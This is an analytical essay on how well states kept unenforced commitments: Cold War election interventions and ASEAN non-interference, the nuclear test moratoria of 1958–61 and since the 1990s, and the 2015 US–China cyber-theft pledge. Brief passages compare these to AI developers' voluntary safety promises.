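Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, measured how often the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000, by means that carried a significant cost. He excluded statements of sympathy and neutral help with running an election. For covert cases he used congressional investigations, declassified documents, memoirs and the archive that the KGB officer Vasili Mitrokhin smuggled to the West. He required reliable evidence for each, such as an official admission, government records or a participant's testimony.

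Levin found 117 interventions, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. Over the same period, independent countries held 937 competitive elections for national executives, and the two powers intervened in 11.3 percent of them. This share is lower than 117 out of 937 because both powers intervened in the same seven elections, and four other interventions were in elections that were not competitive by Levin's criteria. About 64 percent of the interventions were covert. In Thailand in 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to its preferred party. In the Philippines in 1953, an intervention included drugging a candidate shortly before a major press conference.

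One in nine is a lot for conduct that governments say is wrong, though as far as the records show, both powers left most elections alone. Levin could not count interventions by China, Britain or France because their archives are less accessible, so his figure is a minimum for foreign interference in general. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014 and rechecked the earlier period, which together raised the number of cases by 37.4 percent.

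The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke studied a more drastic kind of breach, the replacement of foreign governments. *Covert regime change* (2018) uses archival research to list American attempts during the Cold War. She found 70 between 1947 and 1989, 64 covert and six overt, according to the review *Rule by Secrecy* (2026). The covert attempts included assassination plots, coups and meddling in elections, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019). Thirty-nine of the 64 failed to replace their targets, according to a passage of the book quoted in the magazine The Austrian. O'Rourke's list has no equivalent of Levin's 937 elections, so it cannot show how often American leaders considered overthrowing a government and decided against it, but it does show that they tried to conceal nearly all the attempts they made.

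### Did the rule drive intervention into secrecy?

The United States consistently hid its breaches of the non-intervention rule despite being the most powerful country in the world, which suggests that the rule meant something. Michael Poznansky argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that American leaders hid these breaches to avoid hypocrisy costs, the loss of credibility and support that follows when a government visibly contradicts what it professes. Open violations carried these costs once states had written non-intervention into the UN Charter and regional treaties.

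His argument implies that a government will intervene openly if it has a plausible legal justification and will try to hide its role if it doesn't. In 1961 the Kennedy administration had no good legal case for overthrowing Fidel Castro, so it sent Cuban exiles to the Bay of Pigs and at first denied its role. In 1965 the Johnson administration sent troops openly to the Dominican Republic, saying it had to protect American citizens, and soon won the backing of the OAS. In 1983 the Reagan administration invaded Grenada openly and cited a request from neighbouring Caribbean states.

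These cases fit the argument, but the causation could run the other way. A president who has already decided to send marines can't hide them, so his lawyers will look hard for a justification. The United States openly occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924, before it had accepted the rule. Its later preference for secrecy is what Poznansky would expect, which gives the argument some support. But by then the United States also had a permanent agency for covert action and a rival with nuclear weapons. O'Rourke's data cannot separate these influences because they begin only in 1947, two years after the Charter.

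In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that adversaries sometimes collude to hide an intervention so that the conflict does not escalate. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials knew this but kept it quiet, since publicity would have increased the pressure on them to retaliate against the Soviet Union. The two governments were coordinating to limit the war rather than to protect the ban on intervention.

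The two explanations differ over whom the secrecy was meant to deceive. In Poznansky's account, leaders worry about audiences that would condemn them, while in Carson's, rival powers may both know the truth and hide it from everyone else. Carson's account works best where the superpowers faced each other directly, as in Korea. It explains less about elections, since Levin found only seven cases of both superpowers intervening in the same election.

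The secrecy of election interventions also has a simpler explanation, which is that voters may turn against a candidate who takes foreign money. Covert action can also cost less than an invasion and be easier to hide from a reluctant legislature. Leaders may lose little support at home for hypocrisy. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* reports surveys finding that citizens of countries such as the United States do not mind when their own government interferes in elections elsewhere. If so, leaders who hide such operations are more likely to fear the reaction abroad than the reaction at home.

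There is some evidence that governments fear being accused of double standards. Keohane describes how Britain bombarded Algiers in 1816 to suppress piracy, losing more than a hundred British lives, although the pirates did little harm to British shipping. Britain was urging other European governments to help it end the African slave trade and worried that they would call it a hypocrite if it tolerated the enslavement of Europeans. That case concerns a different norm, but it shows that fear of such a charge can be enough to make a government act.

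Most of the American operations did not stay covert, according to O'Rourke's research as reported in War on the Rocks. If exposure had been ruinous, Washington would presumably have stopped sooner. Poznansky's argument therefore seems right in a modest form. The non-intervention rule gave leaders one reason among several to conceal what they did, and where it mattered, it probably changed how they intervened more than whether they did.

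### Southeast Asia's promise of non-interference

The superpowers mostly intervened in countries much weaker than themselves. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) made a similar promise among neighbours in 1976, when its five members at the time, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, signed the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation. They agreed not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, to renounce the threat or use of force and to settle their disputes peacefully. They had good reason to want this because Indonesia had waged an undeclared war against Malaysia between 1963 and 1966, and several of the governments faced rebels at home whom a hostile neighbour could arm.

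Lee Jones, in *ASEAN, Sovereignty and Intervention in Southeast Asia* (2012), argues that ASEAN's members observed the principle selectively, depending on the interests of the groups that dominated their domestic politics. Indonesia invaded East Timor less than three months before it signed the treaty, and most of its partners sided with it at the United Nations. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, ASEAN's members condemned the invasion as a violation of sovereignty. But Thailand sheltered Cambodian resistance forces, including the Khmer Rouge, and Singapore armed some of the resistance. In 1997, ASEAN postponed Cambodia's imminent admission because the country's second prime minister, Hun Sen, had ousted the first by force.

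Defenders of the rule say that Jones looks at the wrong cases. Amitav Acharya argues in *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001) that ASEAN's norms helped its members manage conflicts with each other and avoid war. East Timor and Cambodia were outside the association when these interventions took place. Both arguments can therefore be largely right. The practised norm would then be narrower than the professed one, ruling out intervention against fellow members but allowing it elsewhere when convenient.

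Still, the peace among members might have come without the treaty. They shared a fear of communism, their economies were growing and several relied on the United States for protection. Members have also fought each other, as Thailand and Cambodia did over their border in 2011 and again in 2025.

Myanmar's 2021 coup tested the non-intervention rule within ASEAN. The army seized power that February, and in April ASEAN's leaders met with the head of the junta and agreed on five points, including an end to the violence, talks among all parties and a special envoy. When the violence continued, ASEAN barred the junta's leader from its October 2021 summit and offered the seat to a non-political representative instead. In 2023 it decided that the Philippines would take Myanmar's turn as chair in 2026.

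But ASEAN did not expel Myanmar or impose joint sanctions, and its members disagreed about how far to go. In June 2023 Thailand hosted talks with the junta's foreign minister, while Indonesia, which chaired ASEAN that year, stayed away. Each side could cite an ASEAN principle, because the association's charter, in force since 2008, commits members to democracy and human rights as well as non-interference. ASEAN's restraint does not show that the non-interference rule influenced its members, because governments that had little wish to confront the generals would have behaved in much the same way without it. Keohane raises this problem about norms in general, noting that it is hard to tell when they influence leaders and when leaders merely use them as an excuse.

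### Which conduct changed

Powerful states kept trying to decide who governed weaker ones, but they plausibly began to hide more of these attempts and find legal reasons for the rest. Among ASEAN's members, the non-intervention rule may have had a larger effect on whether governments intervened at all, although other causes of restraint are hard to rule out.

One likely reason for the difference is that neighbours can retaliate in kind. If Indonesia armed rebels in Malaysia, Malaysia could do the same in Indonesia, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Guatemala could not retaliate in kind against the United States for a coup. Usually, the superpowers were not responding to each other's breaches in the same election either. American and Soviet officials often claimed afterwards that they were, but Levin found that the other side had interfered in only about 6 percent of the elections concerned.

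The treaties on minority rights after the First World War failed for a related reason. The victors imposed them on the new states of Eastern Europe but refused to accept equivalent duties towards their own minorities, so the new states had little reason to comply once the pressure stopped. Krasner notes that these states repudiated the treaties when it became clear that nobody would enforce them.

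Secrecy can both protect and weaken a rule like non-intervention. In an assurance game, a hidden breach does less damage than an open one because the other players still expect compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, concealment makes cheating more attractive. Secrecy also prevents the exchange of complaint and excuse that Kratochwil and Ruggie regard as evidence of a norm's strength. When a secret operation becomes public years later, other governments learn that the rule was weaker than they thought, and may reasonably wonder whether they have missed other breaches.

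## The nuclear test moratoria of 1958–1961 and since the 1990s

A moratorium is a declared suspension of an activity, usually without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept the first moratorium on nuclear tests from November 1958 to August 1961, and most nuclear-armed states have kept another since the 1990s. Unlike secret funding of a foreign party, which can stay hidden for years, a nuclear explosion in the open air can't be concealed. When a government tested during a moratorium, its rivals therefore usually knew within days and had to decide how to respond.

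### Three governments stop testing

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing, but said that it might resume if the United States went ahead with its next series. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping then. As Eisenhower complained in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), it had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, and everyone knew that an American series was about to begin.

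That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that an inspection system could police a ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) then offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar promise. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to start talks on 31 October but not to stop testing, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a Los Alamos scientist who helped run the American tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

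The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests, on 1 and 3 November. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Moscow said it would continue until it had matched the number of American and British tests since 31 March. On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer. He continued the suspension anyway "for the time being", but warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon follow. The Soviet Union then stopped, well short of the number it had claimed the right to reach, and none of the three governments tested again for almost three years.

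The promises became looser during that time. *Time* reported that Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of 1959 over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the country's nuclear weapons. He then let it expire. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. The Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

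France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator in Geneva then warned that more French tests might compel his country to resume its own. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September.

President Kennedy first tried to save part of the arrangement. In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, issued on 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961) offered to end all atmospheric tests that produced fallout. The Soviet Union tested again on 4 and 5 September. Kennedy then ordered American tests to resume, though only in laboratories and underground, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. Governments carried out 178 tests that year,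 more than in any other year, compared with none in 1959 and three, all French, in 1960.

In January 1963, Kennedy said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he had no intention of accepting another indefinite moratorium. That August the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground.

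### Why Eisenhower waited and Kennedy did not

Strictly speaking, the Soviet Union broke no promise in November 1958. It had never agreed to stop testing on 31 October, and the American and British tests that summer had released it from its conditional declaration of March. However, its two tests defied a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly and did not meet the condition on which the United States had stopped testing. In 1961 the Soviet Union did have a promise in force, but the wording left room for argument because the promise depended on the Western powers not testing, and France had tested.

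The two episodes also differed greatly in size. The first consisted of two tests in three days, which looked like the end of a series. In 1961, according to the foreword to Ogle's history, the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including 14 of more than a megaton (the equivalent of a million tons of TNT). One of them, at about 50 megatons, remains the largest man-made explosion.

Eisenhower also had little to lose by waiting. The United States had just completed its own tests, and its laboratories had plenty of results to analyse. Ogle recalls that the people who ran the tests were exhausted and most welcomed the break. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought a few months hardly mattered when it took four years to turn a tested design into a stockpiled weapon. But the general in charge of the AEC's weapons work recommended immediate American tests if the Soviet Union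 tested again, and the AEC's chairman was reluctant to ask the president for permission before that happened. A third Soviet test that November could therefore have ended the moratorium in its first weeks.

By 1961 the moratorium had lost much of its support in Washington. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Kennedy to resume testing unless the talks progressed quickly, and in a July Gallup poll Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one, whatever the Soviet Union did. Kennedy resisted. He asked a panel of scientists whether they would still favour underground tests if the Soviet Union responded by testing in the atmosphere. Bradbury and the panel's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, said no, but John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory said yes. In August Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests without committing himself to carrying them out, but he told Macmillan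 that he doubted he could wait much beyond the new year.

The Soviet Union offered several excuses for resuming nuclear tests in 1961. It blamed Western threats over Berlin, which East Germany had begun to divide on 13 August, and complained about the French tests. It also claimed that the United States was only waiting for a pretext to test underground. The White House (1961) replied that the Soviet Union had created the Berlin crisis itself.

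The timing supports the White House's position on Berlin. At a meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an intelligence official named Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been organising the tests since the spring, well before the border closed. The claim about American intentions had more substance, because Kennedy was under pressure to test and had approved preparations. But he had not decided to resume testing, and his negotiator presented new treaty proposals in Geneva on 28 August, the same day that the Soviet Union warned aircraft to avoid part of Siberia.

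A moratorium on testing does not forbid preparations, so a side that prepares in secret has an advantage when the moratorium ends. The American military had disbanded the organisation that ran tests overseas and largely dismantled its Pacific test site. In late 1959 the Secretary of Defense ordered all test preparations to end from 1 January 1960, the first day the United States considered itself free to resume testing. Nevada was in better condition because research on detecting explosions had funded some new tunnels there, but the engineers were short of cable. The construction work still to be done limited how Kennedy could respond, so he held back from atmospheric tests partly out of necessity.

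Kennedy also had political reasons to respond. Ogle quotes him telling Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that he had to do something when two of the first three Soviet tests had followed his offer. Kennedy added that he did not know whether he had made the right decision. Only a month earlier, his scientific panel had found no urgent technical need to resume testing, which suggests that he was responding to the breach more than trying to catch up with Soviet weapons.

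The comparison suggests that a breach is easier to forgive when it is small, ends quickly and does the other side little harm. It does not show how much each factor mattered, because all three changed together between 1958 and 1961. It also does not show that the moratorium would have lasted without the Soviet tests.

### What the monitors could detect

Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect. The CIA's *Daily Brief* (1958) reported that three acoustic stations had picked up the Soviet test of 3 November that day, and that sensors had recorded electromagnetic signals from the test of 1 November. Aircraft could later collect radioactive debris to confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

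Underground tests were much harder to identify. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different patterns of seismic waves. But when a small event is recorded thousands of kilometres away, background noise can hide the difference. The Geneva experts had hoped that their proposed network could identify explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, and a review also found about twice as many comparable earthquakes as the experts had assumed. American officials concluded that the true limit was closer to 20 kilotons.

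In January 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described how a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity, where the hot gas would expand into empty space before it pressed on the rock. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. In a small nuclear test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the factor was closer to 70, still enough to make a test of several kilotons look like one of less than a tenth of a kiloton.

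Because instruments could not identify the cause of every tremor, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious ones. In April 1961 it asked for up to 20 inspections a year in each country and later reduced this to 12. The Soviet Union would accept only three and regarded more as a cover for spying. It also wanted the inspections run by a three-member body, with one member from each bloc and one neutral, which would have given the Soviet Union a veto.

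Kennedy's scientific panel reported in August 1961 that the Soviet Union could have been testing secretly underground, but that there was no evidence either way. Such uncertainty can weaken a promise even when everyone keeps it, as in the games with noisy monitoring. The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests, so its members could verify most of what they had agreed without inspecting each other's territory. But this also made the treaty shallower, since the superpowers could move their testing underground and continue for decades.

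Monitoring has improved greatly since then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear test explosions and provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations, most of which now operate. Seismometers record waves in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can leak even from underground tests. The network can generally detect explosions of around a kiloton anywhere in the world, and much smaller ones in some regions. It detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from that first test.

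Decoupling remains a concern. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives, intended to make it easier to detect the decoupled tests that China is alleged to conduct in secret. The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once the treaty enters into force.

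### Thirty years without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (Digi24, *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*). Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, but promised not to test as long as the United States did not.

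In practice, almost all testing has stopped anyway:

| State | Last announced nuclear test |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | October 1990 |
| Britain | November 1991 |
| United States | September 1992 |
| France | January 1996 |
| China | July 1996 |
| India | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 |
| North Korea | September 2017 |

The present moratorium also survived early departures. The Soviet Union, France and the United States all suspended testing in 1991 and 1992. China, which had not joined them, tested in October 1993. President Clinton ordered preparations for possible American tests but kept the suspension in place. In June 1995 France announced that it would leave its own moratorium for a limited series of tests. It carried out six, amid protests and boycotts, then stopped for good and signed the comprehensive treaty. No other government that had suspended testing resumed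 in response. As in November 1958, other governments could tolerate tests that were clearly going to end. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions after their tests in 1998, although neither had promised not to test, and both then declared moratoria of their own.

This restraint may owe less to the norm than it seems. The United States has conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests, and its laboratories can now study weapons with computer simulations and experiments that fall short of a nuclear explosion. It therefore gives up little by not testing, and it would lose part of its lead if everyone started again. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that other countries would follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the moratorium may be fairly shallow for the countries with the most test data and more demanding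 for those with less.

### Disputes over very small tests

The present moratorium has no single agreed text, so governments can disagree about what it forbids. The United States, Britain and France hold that the comprehensive treaty bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. This zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. A slightly different experiment could release nuclear energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT, and distant seismometers could not reliably distinguish the two.

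American officials have accused Russia and China of violating the zero-yield standard. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to it. Both countries deny the charge. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes unless inspectors can visit the test sites.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought Trump was talking about missiles. A few days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump repeated the idea several times, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об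 «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, and Russia warned that it would test if the United States did.

Trump justified his statement by alleging that others were already testing in secret. He was appealing to equal treatment under the moratorium while threatening to leave it. If the allegation is true, the practised norm among some powers may already allow very small tests. But even a false accusation could destroy a moratorium that everyone was keeping. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, told Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power could set off a "domino effect". As of early October 2026, no country had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017.

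### How far the comparison applies to companies

Only three governments took part in the first moratorium, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Each can watch the others closely and knows that its own test might lead the rest to resume testing. There are more AI developers, and a new one can enter the market far more easily than a country can build a bomb. France, which had not promised to stop testing, gave one of the three governments an excuse to leave the moratorium when it tested in 1960 and 1961. An AI developer that has made no safety commitments could give those that have a similar excuse.

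A nuclear test is a single event with a date, a place and usually a seismic signal. Training an AI model takes weeks or months inside a data centre, and a developer can skip a safety check without leaving a trace that competitors could detect. Developers' promises therefore resemble the disputed ban on very small tests more than the ban on atmospheric explosions. Preparation is even harder to separate from the forbidden act, since a company that pauses a model's release can keep improving it and may be further ahead when the pause ends.

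## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber-theft

In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal business secrets through computer networks to help their own companies. A breach of this promise is much harder to establish than a nuclear test. A company may not notice that someone has copied its files. If it does, it may not know who copied them, on whose orders and for what purpose. All of these facts determine whether the theft broke the promise.

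### What the two presidents promised

President Obama and President Xi Jinping announced the agreement in Washington on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

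The pledge covered only theft intended to benefit companies, so it did not restrict espionage for the state. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the agency that manages the federal workforce. The pledge would not have forbidden this theft, because such records are useful to spies rather than companies. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed grudging respect for the operation.

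The pledge also left out hackers who act without their government's knowledge. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese, and that Obama completely understood this. Xi's summary of the pledge, in the interpreter's translation, omitted the condition about commercial advantage. Taken literally, it would also have barred China from stealing a missile design for its army.

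The pledge demanded much more of China than of the United States, which, Obama said, already did not spy for commercial gain. If that was true, the pledge was deep for China and shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' terms, and the United States could not answer a breach in kind without giving up its own rule. It therefore had to threaten something else.

### The threat of sanctions

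In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, accused a unit of the Chinese army of having stolen from foreign companies for years. China's foreign ministry called such accusations irresponsible. Within months Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the United States spied, and China accused it of hypocrisy. The United States answered that every state spies for its security, but that stealing to enrich companies is different.

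*A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's briefing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how US pressure on China grew. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. By the summer, news reports suggested that his government was ready to impose them on Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

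Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate an agreement. After securing China's promise, Obama warned that he would still impose sanctions on hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

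Segal and Laskai add that China reached similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada, and accepted a G20 statement against commercial cyber-theft. Because China had made the promise to other governments as well as the United States, they too could complain of a breach in their own name.

### Counting the intrusions

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye examined 72 hacker groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. Using data from its investigations for hacked companies and from the security products it sold, it found 262 cases since early 2013 in which one of these groups had entered a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations elsewhere.

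The number of active intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, 2016) reported FireEye's estimate of a 90 percent fall over two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye could see only part of the hacking, because its view depended on who its customers were and it could not count intrusions that nobody noticed. But it sold protection against these hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.

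A bigger difficulty is that the pledge did not forbid intrusions as such. Counting intrusions therefore does not settle whether Chinese hackers kept the promise, because a single theft for a Chinese manufacturer would have broken it and hundreds of break-ins for military secrets would not. FireEye found that 13 groups had entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. In the spring of 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group collected files on navigational software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them. Such software has both military and commercial uses. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state and whether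 their motives were economic.

### Why did the intrusions fall?

The decline began more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can at most have deepened or prolonged it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, but thought China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

The American indictments and the reform of the Chinese military fit the timing better. The Justice Department charged the five officers in May 2014. Xi had taken charge of a new internet security body that February. He was also centralising control over the army's hackers and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to work for companies on the side.

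If American pressure had been the main cause, we would expect intrusions to fall more in the United States than elsewhere. FireEye's total cannot show this clearly because most of the cases were American, so a fall in those alone would have lowered it. Segal and Laskai write that Chinese attacks on other countries increased in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia. One group that FireEye followed seems to have stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but went on to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan. These cases suggest that American pressure changed which countries some hackers attacked.

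Other groups carried on as before. One attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, which makes it unlikely that they all obeyed a single order from Beijing. However, some of the groups may have been contractors or criminals whom the government did not fully control.

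The hackers may also have only become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have already planned to move espionage from the army's relatively careless hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency. The pledge would then have earned China diplomatic credit for a change it wanted anyway. This explanation is difficult to test because concealment and compliance both leave investigators with fewer intrusions to count. But Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official with access to far more than FireEye's data, said in November 2018 that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to Reuters. His statement suggests that at least part of the decline was real, unless he meant only the attacks that the United States had detected.

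Pressure and military reform therefore probably began the decline, and the pledge may have helped to sustain it for a year or two. China may have largely kept its promise at first, even though the promise had little effect.

### The accusations of 2018

In August 2017 the Office of the United States Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's technology practices. Its March 2018 report concluded that China conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. That November, its *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) said that the thefts had since become more frequent and more sophisticated.

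American officials also accused China of breaking the pledge itself. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said on 1 November that China had obviously not kept its commitment. A week later Joyce said China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", though he added that compliance was "not black and white". According to Bloomberg, he said the situation had deteriorated over the previous year. He attributed the attempted thefts to people based in China, and only sometimes to its government.

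The public evidence was weaker than these statements suggested. The Trade Representative's update prominently cited an October 2018 indictment in which the Justice Department accused Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers of stealing jet engine designs. The pledge forbade this kind of theft, since a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build its own engine, but the alleged intrusions ran from January 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge existed. In another case, a Chinese intelligence officer cultivated an employee of an American engine maker, invited him to lecture in China and then tried to copy the contents of his work computer. This was mostly traditional spying, and it is doubtful that a promise about cyber-theft covered it.

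The update was more persuasive about APT10. This group attacked companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which could give it access to many clients at once. The Department of Homeland Security warned in October 2018 that such attacks were continuing, and FireEye believed that many of APT10's operations supported theft for Chinese companies. Security companies also reported that inactive Chinese groups had resumed work. Joyce and Sessions may have had stronger evidence, but outsiders could not check it. Inside Cybersecurity reported that, after the March report, the State Department repeated the Trade Representative's finding and said it was closely monitoring China's adherence, but did not comment on specific allegations.

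China rejected the whole investigation. Its commerce ministry called it "irresponsible" and "not objective" at the start, and in September 2018 the government published a 71-page paper in which it dismissed the findings and accused the United States of "trade bullyism". But China did not renounce the pledge. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the two governments disputed how the norm applied, not whether it was valid.

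### Why nobody could settle the dispute

To prove a breach, the United States had to show that a particular group carried out an intrusion, that the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help companies. FireEye identifies groups from clues such as their tools, working hours and software language settings, though a careful hacker can fake some of these. Proving government support is harder, since the groups include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. To prove the purpose, an investigator may have to find out who eventually used the stolen data.

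These doubts compound, so a government could have good evidence at every step and still have a weak case. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator is 80 percent sure of the group's identity, 80 percent sure that the government supported the group if the identification is right, and 80 percent sure of a commercial purpose if both are right. The chance that the case is a breach is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

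China could therefore say that the hackers were criminals or that the accusation lacked proof. The United States could spy on a foreign company and say that it was looking for military information. An outsider who found the intrusion might be unable to disprove either country's claim that it was complying.

No agreed body could decide between the two governments. The pledge set up a hotline and twice-yearly meetings of senior officials. But the officials reviewed how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, not whether either government had stolen anything. When the United States objected to China's technology-licensing rules in the same dispute, it could take the complaint to the World Trade Organization, but on hacking, its own Trade Representative investigated, reached the verdict and imposed the penalty.

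That penalty was also poorly designed to enforce the pledge. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports over four complaints, only one of which was hacking, so China could not expect to escape the tariffs just by stopping the thefts. Segal and Laskai suggest that worsening relations may have persuaded Chinese officials that they had little to gain from honouring the agreement. The tariffs cannot have started the new wave of hacking, because security companies dated it from mid-2017 and the first tariffs came in July 2018. But they may have removed a reason to end it, much as false alarms do in the games with noisy monitoring.

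The cyber pledge depended on the motive for an intrusion, which monitors cannot observe, whereas the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the explosions that monitors could detect. A ban on breaking into foreign companies' networks for any reason would have been easier to police, but both governments presumably wanted to keep spying on arms makers. AI developers' promises can have the same weakness as the cyber pledge when they depend on a judgement that the developer makes for itself, such as whether safeguards are adequate.

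### What survived

Governments kept using the pledge as a standard after concluding that China was breaking it. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two alleged members of APT10, and Britain and Australia said publicly that the group's hacking went against commitments China had made to them and at the G20. In July 2021, almost six years after the pledge, the Biden administration accused hackers working for the Ministry of State Security of stealing research, including work on an Ebola vaccine, and contrasted this with China's promises not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

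The distinction between commercial and state espionage also spread beyond the governments that had negotiated with China. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018, and many governments and companies have since supported it. The declaration condemns cyber-theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, but not espionage in general.

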